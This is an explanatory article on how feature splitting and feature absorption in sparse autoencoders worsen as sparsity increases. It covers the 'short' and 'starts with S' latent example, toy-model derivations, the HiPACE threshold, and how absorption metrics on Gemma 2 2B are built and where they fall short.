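# How feature absorption and feature splitting worsen as sparse autoencoders get sparser

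## What are feature splitting and feature absorption?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts people can understand, called latents. Ideally, each latent stands for one concept, such as French text or words that begin with S. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

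In feature splitting, one concept is spread over several narrower latents. In feature absorption, a latent that seems to represent a general concept doesn't fire on some instances of it, because a more specific latent fires instead and also represents the general concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists both among the known failure modes of SAEs. Both tend to get worse as an SAE gets sparser, meaning that fewer latents fire at a time. This is a problem because sparsity is also what makes latents interpretable.

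### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers called an activation vector. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which carries information to later layers. The SAEs in the two main cases below work on the residual stream.

Single neurons mostly don't correspond to single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A better candidate is a direction, which is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in the activation vector, present more or less strongly depending on the input. The activation for the token "short" would then be roughly the sum of a direction for "starts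 with S", a direction for the word itself, and directions for whatever else the model represents about the token. A feature is a concept that the model represents in this way. Bricken and colleagues don't take a position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are only a convenient description.

A space with a thousand dimensions can hold only a thousand directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on synthetic data and found that the networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features interfere with each other, but the interference stays tolerable as long as only a few features are present at once.

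Superposition makes features hard to recover because, with more candidate directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write the same activation vector as a sum of directions. To choose among them, SAEs look for a sum with few terms, a condition called sparsity.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list f with one number per latent, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

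f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and σ sets negative values (or, in some designs, everything below a threshold) to zero. Each latent has one row of E and one column of D. The row is a detector that determines when the latent fires and how strongly. The column is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Absorption depends on the row and column being free to differ, so that a latent can detect one thing and add another to the reconstruction.

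Training minimises a loss of the form

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where the first term is the reconstruction error, S(f) penalises activity among the latents, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the model under study, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes. The sparsity term is a bet that the shortest description of an activation is also the one in the model's own concepts.

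Early papers such as *Towards Monosemanticity* use "feature" for both the model's concepts and the SAE's units. Later work calls the units "latents". The distinction matters here because absorption is a mismatch between concepts and latents.

### How sparse, and how wide

The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per token. A lower L0 means a sparser SAE. How researchers reach a particular L0 depends on the SAE's design.

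The earliest SAEs for language models use an L1 penalty, where S(f) is the sum of all the latent activations. This gives a smooth training signal, but it penalizes how strongly a latent activates as well as whether it activates, so it pushes active latents below the values that would reconstruct best. In JumpReLU SAEs, each latent has its own learned threshold, below which it outputs zero, and the penalty counts active latents regardless of how strongly they activate. In both designs, the researcher chooses λ and finds out the resulting L0 afterwards, so reaching a target L0 requires a sweep over many values of λ.

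TopK SAEs control sparsity directly instead of using a penalty. For each token, the SAE keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is always k. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used this design at OpenAI in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, but it gives a token with little to represent as many latents as a complicated one. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens. The average is still k, but one of their SAEs used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so the result for one token no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch.

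These details affect comparisons between SAEs. If L0 is tuned through a sweep, two SAEs meant to be equally sparse may not be. Bussmann and colleagues complain that, for this reason, earlier evaluations of JumpReLU SAEs compared models with significantly different sparsity levels.

Width, the number of latents in the dictionary, is a separate choice. An SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59 uses about 0.4% of its dictionary on a typical token. Gao and colleagues trained a much wider SAE, with 16 million latents, on GPT-4. Most of the evidence on absorption comes from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public suite of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Their widths range from about 16,000 to about a million, with several sparsity levels for each location in the model. A successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 models, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation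 of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). With other settings equal, a wider SAE reconstructs better at a given L0, but Lieberum and colleagues warn that it does not always use the extra latents for new concepts.

### Checking a latent against the truth

We can show that a latent misses cases only if we know what the cases are. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024), the paper that named feature absorption, makes this easy by using the task of identifying a token's first letter. Every token made of English letters has a right answer, and Gemma 2 2B, the two-billion-parameter model the paper mostly studies, performs the task well.

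They compare latents with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activation vectors. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector and classifies the vector as a match if the sum is large enough. The weights form a direction, so a probe for "starts with S" also estimates the direction in which the model represents that concept. Cosine similarity measures how closely a latent's direction matches the probe's, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning no alignment. The team trained one probe per letter on 80% of the tokens and tested the probes on the rest.

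A classifier's precision is the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and its recall is the share of true cases it catches. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are high. Absorption lowers recall because the latent misses some true cases, though it is still right whenever it fires.

A k-sparse probe uses only k latents as input, instead of the raw activations. Chanin and colleagues train a probe on all the latents with an L1 penalty on its weights, keep the k latents with the largest weights, and train an ordinary probe on those. If one latent captures the concept, a probe with k = 1 does about as well as one with k = 5, but if the concept is split across several latents, adding the second one improves the probe a lot.

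Probes and similarities only show that information is present, so experimenters use ablation to test whether the model uses it. They run the model on a prompt, set one latent to zero and measure how the output changes. The prompts here contain solved examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and end with an unsolved one, "dog has the first letter:". The experimenters zero the latent at the token "dog", and the score is the logit (the model's raw output score) of the correct letter minus the average logit of the 25 wrong ones. An SAE never reconstructs perfectly, so they add its error back in to prevent the SAE itself from disturbing the answer.

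### Splitting: uppercase and lowercase L

Bricken and colleagues gave the first account of feature splitting. Their example was base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent fired on base64 text. With 4,096 latents, three together covered what that one had covered, and with 16,384 there were many more. Of the three, one fired more on letters and another more on digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded its examples and found readable ASCII text.

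Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern within one Gemma Scope SAE, at layer 0, with a width of about 16,000 and an L0 of 105. Two of its latents align with the probe for the letter L. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with an uppercase "L", such as "LIFT" or "LC". The split shows up in k-sparse probing as a jump in F1 of around 0.08 when the probe goes from one latent to two, after which each further latent adds less than 0.01. For the letter N, which has not split, every added latent raises F1 by less than 0.01.

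They do not think such a split is necessarily a problem. Both latents are easy to find and do what their labels suggest. Some purposes call for a single "starts with L" latent and others for the pair, and anyone who wants the general concept can take the cases where either latent fires. Bricken and colleagues were more optimistic. They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return some ideal set of fine-grained features, and that a smaller dictionary gives a usable summary of that set.

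*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) considers a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. Each new latent is interpretable, but the dictionary no longer has a latent for punctuation in general, which may be the concept the language model uses. The direction for punctuation remains only as a component of each narrow latent's decoder direction. Whether a split does harm seems to depend on how many latents it produces and whether anyone has the full list. A concept split across two latents is easy to reassemble, but one split across hundreds is not, even if every latent has an accurate label.

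### Absorption: the latent that skips "short"

Absorption involves hierarchical features, which are a parent and a child such that the parent is present whenever the child is. For example, "is the word 'short'" is a child of "starts with S". The parent can be present without the child, since many other words start with S.

None of the Gemma Scope SAEs had latents that identified first letters as well as the probes did. To find out why, Chanin and colleagues examined one SAE from layer 3, with a width of about 16,000 and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. That is a respectable score, but a latent that never fired wrongly would reach it by catching only about 68% of the S tokens.

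The researchers ran a prompt containing several words that begin with S. Latent 6510 fired on all of them except "short". The probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it, so the activation does contain the information that the word begins with S. Latent 1085 fired on that token instead, and it responds to variants of that one word, such as "short" and "SHORT".

Latent 1085 looks like a detector for the single word "short", but its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. It also fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510. That comparison must be with latent 6510's usual activation on other S words, because latent 6510 is at zero on "short". A latent's contribution along the probe direction is its activation multiplied by its alignment with the probe, so latent 1085 adds about as much "starts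 with S" to the reconstruction on "short" as latent 6510, the main latent, does on other S words.

The researchers ablated the latents active on "short" one at a time, because arithmetic of this kind does not show that the model's answer depends on latent 1085. Removing latent 1085 lowered the score for the correct letter by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. The score is in logits, which are logarithmic, so a drop of 6 divides the odds of "S" against a typical wrong letter by about 400.

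Latent 1085 also carries much other information about the word "short", so the model might still be naming the first letter from some memorised fact about that word, and the latent's overlap with the probe might be a coincidence. To test this, they repeated the ablation, but first removed the probe direction from the latent by projection and left the rest in place. Ablating the latent then had no significant effect.

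Together, the two ablations establish that the model's answer for this token depends on the general "starts with S" direction, the same one that the probe finds across all S words. In this SAE, that direction reaches "short" through latent 1085. The gap comes from how the SAE divides up the model's representation, which has no gap of its own. One token in one SAE cannot show how common this is, but it does show that it happens, even to a latent that most people would have labelled without hesitation.

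The table sets the arrangement one would hope for beside the one that training produced.

| Latent | Fires on | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S", as hoped | every token that starts with S | "starts with S" |
| "Short", as hoped | "short" | "short" |
| "Starts with S", after absorption | tokens that start with S, except "short" | "starts with S" |
| "Short", after absorption | "short" | "short" and "starts with S" |

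Both arrangements can reconstruct the activation equally well, but absorption uses one active latent for "short" instead of two, so a training objective that rewards sparsity favours absorption.

Nothing alerts a user to the exception. The examples on which latent 6510 fires all start with S, so a person who reads them will label it "starts with S" and wrongly expect it to fire on "short". Chanin and colleagues worry most about using latents to detect problems such as biased or deceptive behaviour, where the missed cases matter most.

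### Neighbouring failures

Chanin and colleagues treat absorption as a bad form of splitting, and the line between the two is blurry. They differ in what happens to the general latent. In a full split it disappears, so a user who looks for a punctuation latent at least finds none. In absorption it remains but fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues give the example of a latent for female names that stops firing on "Lily" once "Lily" has its own latent, but still looks like a latent for all female names.

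Composition is a different failure that can occur without a hierarchy of concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates it with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six latents, one per colour and one per shape, and fire two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE could learn nine latents, one per combination, and fire only one. The second solution is sparser, but it has no latent for "blue". A combined latent such as "red triangle" merges two concepts, neither of which implies the other. In absorption, by contrast, the word "short" always starts with S, so a "short" latent that also carries "starts with S" is never wrong when it fires. The error is in the separate "starts with S" latent, which fails to fire on "short".

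The evidence for composition is uneven. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) reports that SAEs trained on artificial pairs of features learned the pairs rather than the individual features. Commenters objected that the pairs in the first dataset were the data's natural directions, so the SAE had arguably found the right answer, and one of the researchers agreed. Leask and colleagues have better evidence, from real language models. They trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and found that a latent for "Einstein" breaks down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

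The word "absorption" is used in more than one sense. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a parent concept and its children, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear, that collapse into one shared direction, so the specific concepts lose their separate latents. In the "short" case, the specific latent is intact and the general one fails to fire on some inputs where it should. A result about when one of these happens may therefore not hold for the other.

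## Why does training for sparsity reward absorption?

With absorption, one fewer latent is active on tokens such as "short", and the reconstruction is no worse. Chanin and colleagues prove that this lowers the training loss in the simplest case, a parent feature with a single child. Taken literally, their proof implies full absorption at every sparsity level, so it doesn't by itself explain why absorption gets worse as L0 falls.

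### One parent and one child

Let p and c be the directions of the parent and child features, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. When the parent occurs alone, the activation x is p. The child occurs only with the parent, so when the child is present, x = p + c. In the running example, p is "starts with S" and c is whatever else the model represents about the word "short".

The SAE has one latent for each feature and no constant offsets. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the share of the parent direction that the child latent takes over. The proof considers these weights:

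| Latent | Encoder row (detects) | Decoder column (adds) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | p − δc | p |
| Child | c | c + δp |

At δ = 0, each latent detects one feature and adds that same feature. At δ = 1, absorption is complete.

Suppose only the parent is present. The parent latent fires at (p − δc)·p = 1, the child latent fires at c·p = 0, and the reconstruction is p, which is exact. If both features are present, the parent latent fires at (p − δc)·(p + c) = 1 − δ and the child latent fires at c·(p + c) = 1. The decoder then produces

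(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

The two δ terms cancel, so the reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the total activity is 2 − δ instead of 2.

Let A be the probability that the parent occurs alone and B the probability that both features occur. The expected activity of the pair is

A + B(2 − δ)

This falls steadily as δ rises, while the reconstruction error stays at zero. The loss is therefore lowest at δ = 1, for any positive penalty λ and any child that ever occurs. The proof compares only weights of the form in the table, so it does not rule out a different arrangement with a lower loss. It also does not show that training will find the δ = 1 solution.

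### The toy model with four features

Chanin and colleagues tested this with a four-latent SAE trained on synthetic activations built from four orthogonal features in a 50-dimensional space. One feature fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

The researchers then made one of the rarer features a child of the common one. It still fired on 5% of inputs, but only on inputs where the common feature also fired. Parent and child now occurred together on 5% of inputs, and the parent occurred alone on 20%. The expected number of active latents for the pair is

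without absorption: 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.30

with full absorption: 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.25

Absorption removes a sixth of the pair's activity without worsening reconstruction, and it appeared in the trained SAE. The parent latent stopped firing whenever the child feature was present, and the child latent's decoder direction became a combination of the parent and child features. The two independent features kept their clean latents. Only the firing pattern differed between the two runs, so the hierarchy must have caused the change.

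The figures 0.30 and 0.25 count active latents. An L1 penalty depends on the strength of activations, and absorption reduces it by somewhat less if the decoder columns must have length 1. Many SAEs have this constraint because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoder. The absorbed column p + c has length √2, so after rescaling to length 1 the child latent has to fire at about 1.41 instead of 1. The expected total activation then falls from 0.30 to about 0.27. Absorption still lowers the penalty because one activation of 1.41 is smaller than the sum of two activations of 1.

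### The mismatch between encoder and decoder

After full absorption, the parent latent detects p − c but adds p to the reconstruction, while the child latent detects c but adds p + c. In the toy model, this mismatch gives each latent's encoder row and decoder column a cosine similarity of about 0.71, compared with 1 for a latent without absorption.

The parent latent's decoder column is still exactly the parent direction, so it will match a probe perfectly. The encoder row, however, has a negative component along the child's direction. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this mismatch between encoder and decoder to detect absorption, but caution that it may have other causes. It does distinguish absorption from feature hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents mixes the child about equally into the parent latent's encoder and decoder, according to *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and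 Garriga-Alonso, 2025).

### Why a hierarchy makes the saving free

Composition similarly reduces the number of active latents when any two features occur together. But if the features are independent, each also occurs without the other and needs its own latent, so the combination requires a third. In a hierarchy, the child feature never occurs without the parent, so the child's latent can represent the combination and no third latent is needed.

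SAEs with spare latents do learn the third latent. *Broken Latents* (Chanin and Till, 2024) trained an SAE with eight latents on four independent features, each firing on 20% of inputs. The SAE learned a separate latent for the combination of two features, and only that latent fired when both occurred. An SAE can therefore fire fewer latents even when the features aren't hierarchical, but a hierarchy lets it do so without spare latents.

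Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches the same conclusion without assuming weights of any particular form. Dorrell considers an L1 penalty with decoder columns of length 1 and examines which dictionaries could be a local optimum, meaning that no small change lowers the loss. Whether a pair of features can belong to such a dictionary depends on the angle between their directions and on how much each one varies while the other is off. Independent, sparse features can belong at any angle, because each still covers its full range when the other is off. "Labrador" and "dog" cannot both belong unless their directions coincide, which would make them the same feature, because "labrador" is always zero when "dog" is off.

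A dictionary with an intact "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent is therefore unstable. Absorption makes it stable by turning the pair into "labrador" and "dog, but not a labrador", which never fire together. Splitting "dog" into one latent per breed also makes the dictionary stable. Dorrell treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

This theory predicts that a well-trained SAE should contain no latent that fires only when some other latent does. Dorrell checked an SAE trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small and found no violations in about 14 million pairs, drawn from 3,700 of its more active latents. Violations did appear when the same SAE processed text unlike its training data. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loan words fired so widely that it was active whenever a latent for words like "as" was.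 So nested latents are possible, but training had removed them on the text it used. The theory's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and it replaces the encoder with ideal activations, so it cannot predict whether training will settle on absorption or on a full split.

Splitting continues as SAEs get wider for the same geometric reason. Whenever an input activates two latents, a new latent pointing in that input's direction would reconstruct it with less total activity. Dorrell notes that, in the limit of an extremely wide dictionary, one optimal solution gives every data point its own latent.

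### Optimum or trap?

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation, which is that training gets stuck. Their loss measures only reconstruction error, and the activation function enforces sparsity. They prove that if an encoder exists in which one latent responds to all breeds of dog, another exists in which one breed has its own latent and the general latent responds to the rest. They connect patterns like this to partial minima, where small changes to the encoder alone or the decoder alone can't reduce the loss, although changing both might.

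A better training procedure should reduce absorption if the cause is training getting stuck in a poor solution. But if absorption is an optimum of the loss, better training should produce it more reliably, and only a different loss or architecture will help. The toy model supports the second explanation, because its absorbed solution has a lower loss than the clean one and no reconstruction error. Tang and colleagues show that absorbed patterns are possible, but not that training tends to produce them, and their theorem gives no reason for absorption to increase as L0 falls.

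### Why a heavier penalty makes it worse

In the basic calculation, any positive λ leads to full absorption, so increasing λ would change nothing. The sparsity level matters because real hierarchies are less tidy than the one in this calculation, so absorption causes some reconstruction error, and λ determines how much error is worth accepting. Chanin and colleagues tried two kinds of untidy hierarchy in their toy model.

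In the first, the strength of the parent feature varied from input to input. The trained SAE behaved as follows:

| Parent strength | Child strength | Parent latent fires at | Child latent fires at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

Chanin and colleagues use the term "partial absorption" for cases where the parent latent still fires when the child is present, but only weakly. Below a certain parent strength, the latent stops firing.

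The numbers fit the earlier derivation with δ = 0.78. The child latent supplies 0.78 of the parent direction every time, and the parent latent adds the rest, which is 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. The child latent's activation also fits, since a column of c + 0.78p has length 1.27. At a parent strength of 0.75, the child latent supplies slightly too much. The parent latent can't correct this because its activation can't go below zero, so it stays at zero and a small error remains.

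A higher δ therefore reduces activity on most inputs but increases the error on inputs where the parent is weak. A heavier sparsity penalty raises the best δ, so the parent latent is inactive on more of the inputs that contain its feature.

In the second experiment, the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The parent latent fired at 0.67 when both were present, which corresponds to a δ of about a third. Absorption causes reconstruction error when the child occurs alone, because the child latent then adds some of the parent direction to an activation that has none.

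A small extension of the derivation shows how this depends on λ. If C is the probability that the child occurs alone, the squared error on those inputs is δ², and moving from no absorption to a share δ changes the loss by

Cδ² − λBδ

The loss is lowest at δ = λB/(2C), capped at 1. With 95% co-occurrence, B/C is 19, so a λ of 0.02 gives a δ of 0.19, a λ of 0.04 gives 0.38, and anything above about 0.105 gives full absorption. Because the formula assumes the same restricted weights as before, the prediction that absorption increases with λ is more reliable than the exact values. A toy experiment with 95% co-occurrence also found this increase. When the L1 coefficient was raised from 0.005 to 0.02, the parent latent stopped firing entirely on inputs with both features.

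The ratio B/C also suggests which features are absorbed first. A child that almost never occurs without its parent is absorbed even under a light sparsity penalty, while children that occur without their parents more often are absorbed only as the penalty rises. An SAE with a lower L0 should therefore show more absorption within each hierarchy and absorption in more hierarchies.

All of this assumes an L1 penalty. The penalty in a JumpReLU SAE counts active latents, so reducing the parent latent's activation from 1 to 0.22 doesn't lower the penalty unless 0.22 is below that latent's threshold. This penalty should therefore favour full absorption over partial absorption.

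### Why a tighter budget makes it worse

TopK and BatchTopK SAEs also show absorption, even though they have no sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues showed this with twelve orthogonal features. Ten fired independently on 15% of inputs each. The other two were a parent that fired on 40% of inputs and a child that fired on 60% of those, or 24% of all inputs. They trained a BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active latents per input and found a clear absorption pattern between the parent and child latents.

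An input contains 10 × 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 2.14 features on average, slightly more than the budget allows, so an SAE with one clean latent per feature must leave some of them out. Full absorption saves one latent on the 24% of inputs that contain the child. This lowers the average to 1.90 latents, and every feature fits within the budget. Under a fixed budget, absorption therefore improves reconstruction at the same L0, which is the usual basis for comparing SAEs.

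In this toy model, a budget of three would leave room for all the features, and absorption would bring no benefit. In a language model, a typical token probably involves more features than any practical budget can cover, so a freed slot can always be used for another feature. As the budget shrinks, the features left without a slot are increasingly important, so each freed slot reduces the error by more.

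### Tied weights as a toy remedy

Absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ, so one possible remedy is to make them the same. In an SAE with tied weights, each latent uses a single direction both to detect a feature and to help reconstruct the activation. Some early SAEs for language models worked this way, but the design became less common after *Towards Monosemanticity* used separate encoders and decoders.

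*Broken Latents* reports that a tied SAE recovers the parent and the child cleanly in the toy model with four features. In this case, the sparsity penalty discourages absorption instead of rewarding it. A latent that detects p − c must also add p − c to the reconstruction, so when the parent occurs alone, the SAE has to fire the p + c latent as well to cancel the unwanted part. With columns of length 1, this mixed pair has an expected activity of about 0.35, compared with 0.30 for the clean pair. If the parent occurred alone less than about 1.4 times as often as it occurred with the child, the mixed pair would have a lower penalty even with tied weights.

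*Broken Latents* also tests SAEs whose number of latents doesn't match the number of features. Tied SAEs with more latents than features still recovered a parent and its two children, and the extra latents died, but tied SAEs with too few latents failed. In one experiment, an SAE with five latents was trained on twenty features, two of which were children of a parent not important enough to get its own latent. Each child's latent absorbed part of the parent's direction and a negative part of the other child's direction. When the parent was instead the most important feature in the data, the SAE represented the parent and children with two mixed latents and used the third for something else.

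Chanin and Till also trained tied JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and still found problematic patterns. They believe that SAEs trained on language models almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features, and tied weights failed under that condition in the toy experiments. They added a loss term that penalises a latent for overlapping with inputs on which it fires only weakly. This restored clean latents in the toy settings, although in one case the SAE dropped the parent feature. They could not get it to work well on a real language model, and suspect that strong and weak activations are harder to tell apart there.

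### HiPACE: when children collapse into their parent

Zhang and colleagues derive an exact sparsity threshold for absorption, but they use the term to mean that specific latents disappear into a general one, rather than stop it from firing.

The model behind the threshold is a family of child concepts, such as kinds of fruit. Each child's direction is the sum of a shared parent direction of length 1 and a part of its own of length α. The parts are all at right angles. When k children are present, the activation contains the parent direction k times over, plus k individual parts. The penalty is λ for each active latent, and Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to encode the activation:

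- One latent per child reconstructs it exactly and costs λk.
- A single parent latent, firing at strength k, costs only λ but leaves out the k individual parts, for an error of α²k.

The costs are equal when λk = λ + α²k, which gives the threshold

λ = α²k/(k − 1)

When λ is above the threshold, the single parent latent gives a lower loss than the child latents. For example, with three children present and α² = 0.25, the threshold is λ = 0.375, where both options have a loss of 1.125. If λ rises to 0.5, the loss is 1.5 with the three child latents and 1.25 with the parent latent.

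Each child latent in this model already carries the parent direction, just as the "short" latent carries "starts with S". Below the threshold, the dictionary therefore resembles one in which absorption, in Chanin and colleagues' sense, is complete and no separate parent latent remains. Crossing the threshold removes the specific latents rather than stopping a general one from firing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not predict when a latent will fail to fire on part of its concept, so we can't use the formula to find the L0 at which a "starts with S" latent will stop firing on "short".

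The researchers tested the threshold on synthetic data with 30 combinations of family size and α². In all 30, the parent latent began to give the lower loss on at least half of the inputs with two or more active children at a λ within about 5% of the prediction. This test compared the losses of the two options directly and involved no trained SAEs, so it confirms that the formula still works when the number of active children varies, but not that training finds the option with the lower loss. When they trained TopK SAEs on 16 of the combinations, the switch came within one step of the predicted budget in 12. The other four all had families of 16 children, and those SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's individual parts.

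The evidence from a real language model is weaker. For Pythia-160m, Zhang and colleagues predicted in advance that families with a higher estimated threshold would share a single top latent less often. They required a correlation of −0.6 or lower and found +0.41. They attributed the failure to their measure's heavy dependence on family size, and developed another measure that compares how well the SAE's decoder directions match the parent and the children. On families they had not used to develop it, the new measure correlated with the threshold in the predicted direction, at −0.605 in layer 6 and −0.914 in layer 11.

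Both measures use family size in place of k, the number of children present at once. When a token names one fruit, k is 1. The loss is then λ with a single child latent and λ + α² with the parent latent, so under the theorem the parent never has the lower loss. The later correlations suggest that SAE dictionaries reflect how closely a family's members resemble each other, but they don't directly test the threshold.

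## How are absorption and splitting measured, and can the measures be trusted?

Researchers mostly use two metrics for absorption. The ablation metric counts tokens on which a single latent replaces a concept's main latents and the model's answer depends on that replacement. The projection metric measures how much of the concept's direction comes from latents other than the main ones. Both detect clear cases such as "short", but they give widely different estimates of how much absorption there is, and SAE designs can rank differently for concepts other than first letters.

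### Why first letters?

For most concepts, nobody has a complete list of the cases a latent should activate on. Whether a sentence is sarcastic or deceptive, for example, is a matter of judgement and depends on context. But a token's first letter depends only on the token, so Chanin and colleagues could label every alphabetic token in the vocabulary automatically.

The task also has hierarchies built in, because each word implies its first letter. Gemma 2 2B names the first letter with high accuracy for tokens of every length, although it gets worse at spelling out the whole token as tokens get longer. So when a first-letter latent doesn't fire where it should, the reason is unlikely to be that the model doesn't know the letter. Because the answer is a single token, an experimenter can ablate a latent and measure the effect directly in the model's output.

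Finding a letter's main latent is usually easy. Picking the latent whose encoder row has the highest cosine similarity with the probe gave nearly identical results to using a k-sparse probe with k = 1. Chanin and colleagues also checked that the model uses these latents. They set the latent for a token's true first letter to zero and raised the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its usual level. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, the model's answer shifted substantially towards the new letter on average, but it switched completely for some tokens and didn't change at all for others. Absorption is one possible reason for this variation, since zeroing a main latent does nothing on a token where it is already inactive.

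### Counting splits

The splitting count also relies on k-sparse probes. Chanin and colleagues start with the latent that best identifies a letter, then add the next-best one. If the probe's F1 rises by more than 0.03, the added latent counts as part of a split and joins the letter's main latents. They chose 0.03 because it separates clear splits, such as the one for the letter L, from other additions. They think any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works well.

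Suppose a main latent never fires wrongly and catches 68% of a letter's tokens, for an F1 of 0.81. A second latent that never fires wrongly must catch about another 4% of the letter's tokens to meet the threshold, a 0.03 rise in F1. A latent for a single word catches far fewer, so the threshold correctly excludes absorbing latents such as "short" from the main latents.

But the count also misses very fine splits. If "starts with S" split into a hundred latents that each caught 1% of the tokens, adding any one latent would raise F1 by at most 0.02, so the count would show one main latent and no split. Both absorption metrics start from the list of main latents, so they could treat the other 99 as absorbing latents, even though no general latent exists whose cases they could have taken over.

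A minimum standard for main latents would catch this. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a hierarchical SAE design, keeps the 0.03 threshold but accepts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4. Each of the hundred latents would score about 0.02. Splitting counts from different papers are hard to compare because implementations differ on details like this.

### The ablation metric

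The original absorption metric works letter by letter:

1. Train the probe and use the splitting count to find the letter's main latents.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are at zero. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. For each of these tokens, estimate how far the score for the correct letter would fall if each active latent were ablated.
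4. Count the token as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.

The result is

absorption rate = cases of absorption / tokens that the probe classifies correctly

Step 3 uses integrated gradients, which approximate the effect of an ablation by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input. This avoids running the model separately for every latent.

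The token "short" easily passes both tests in step 4. The absorption rate counts a token that the main latents miss only if it passes step 4. If the probe classifies 1,000 tokens correctly, the main latents do not activate on 150 of them, and 50 of those pass step 4, the absorption rate is 5%. The metric does not explain the other 100 misses.

Step 2 uses only tokens that the probe gets right. This is fair because a single latent could also have separated those tokens from the other letters. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a latent with a ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. A linear probe draws the same kind of boundary.

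Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting the data, and describe each as the rough midpoint of a range that gives similar results. The range for the lead over the runner-up is 0.5 to 3.0. They also tried scoring the correct letter against the best wrong letter instead of the average wrong letter. The absorption curve kept nearly the same shape across layers 0 to 3, and the average, which they use, gave slightly lower rates.

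The cosine threshold of 0.025 is very loose. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, where the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about 0.02 in magnitude, so roughly one random direction in nine would exceed the threshold. Chanin and colleagues use this test only as a quick way to skip latents that are clearly unrelated to the probe, and they rely on the ablation for evidence.

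### Where the ablation metric falls short

The absorption metric stops working past layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. The model answers at the end of the prompt, so its attention heads have to move information about the first letter there from the original token, which happens at around layer 18. After that, ablating a latent at the original token has almost no effect on the answer, whatever the latent represents. Chanin and colleagues believe that absorption continues in later layers, but their metric can't detect it there.

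They also think the metric underestimates absorption in the layers where it does work, because it requires the main latents to be completely inactive and one other latent to be clearly dominant. It would therefore miss the partial absorption seen in the toy models. It would also miss a token on which two latents contributed equally, because neither would exceed the other by 1.0.

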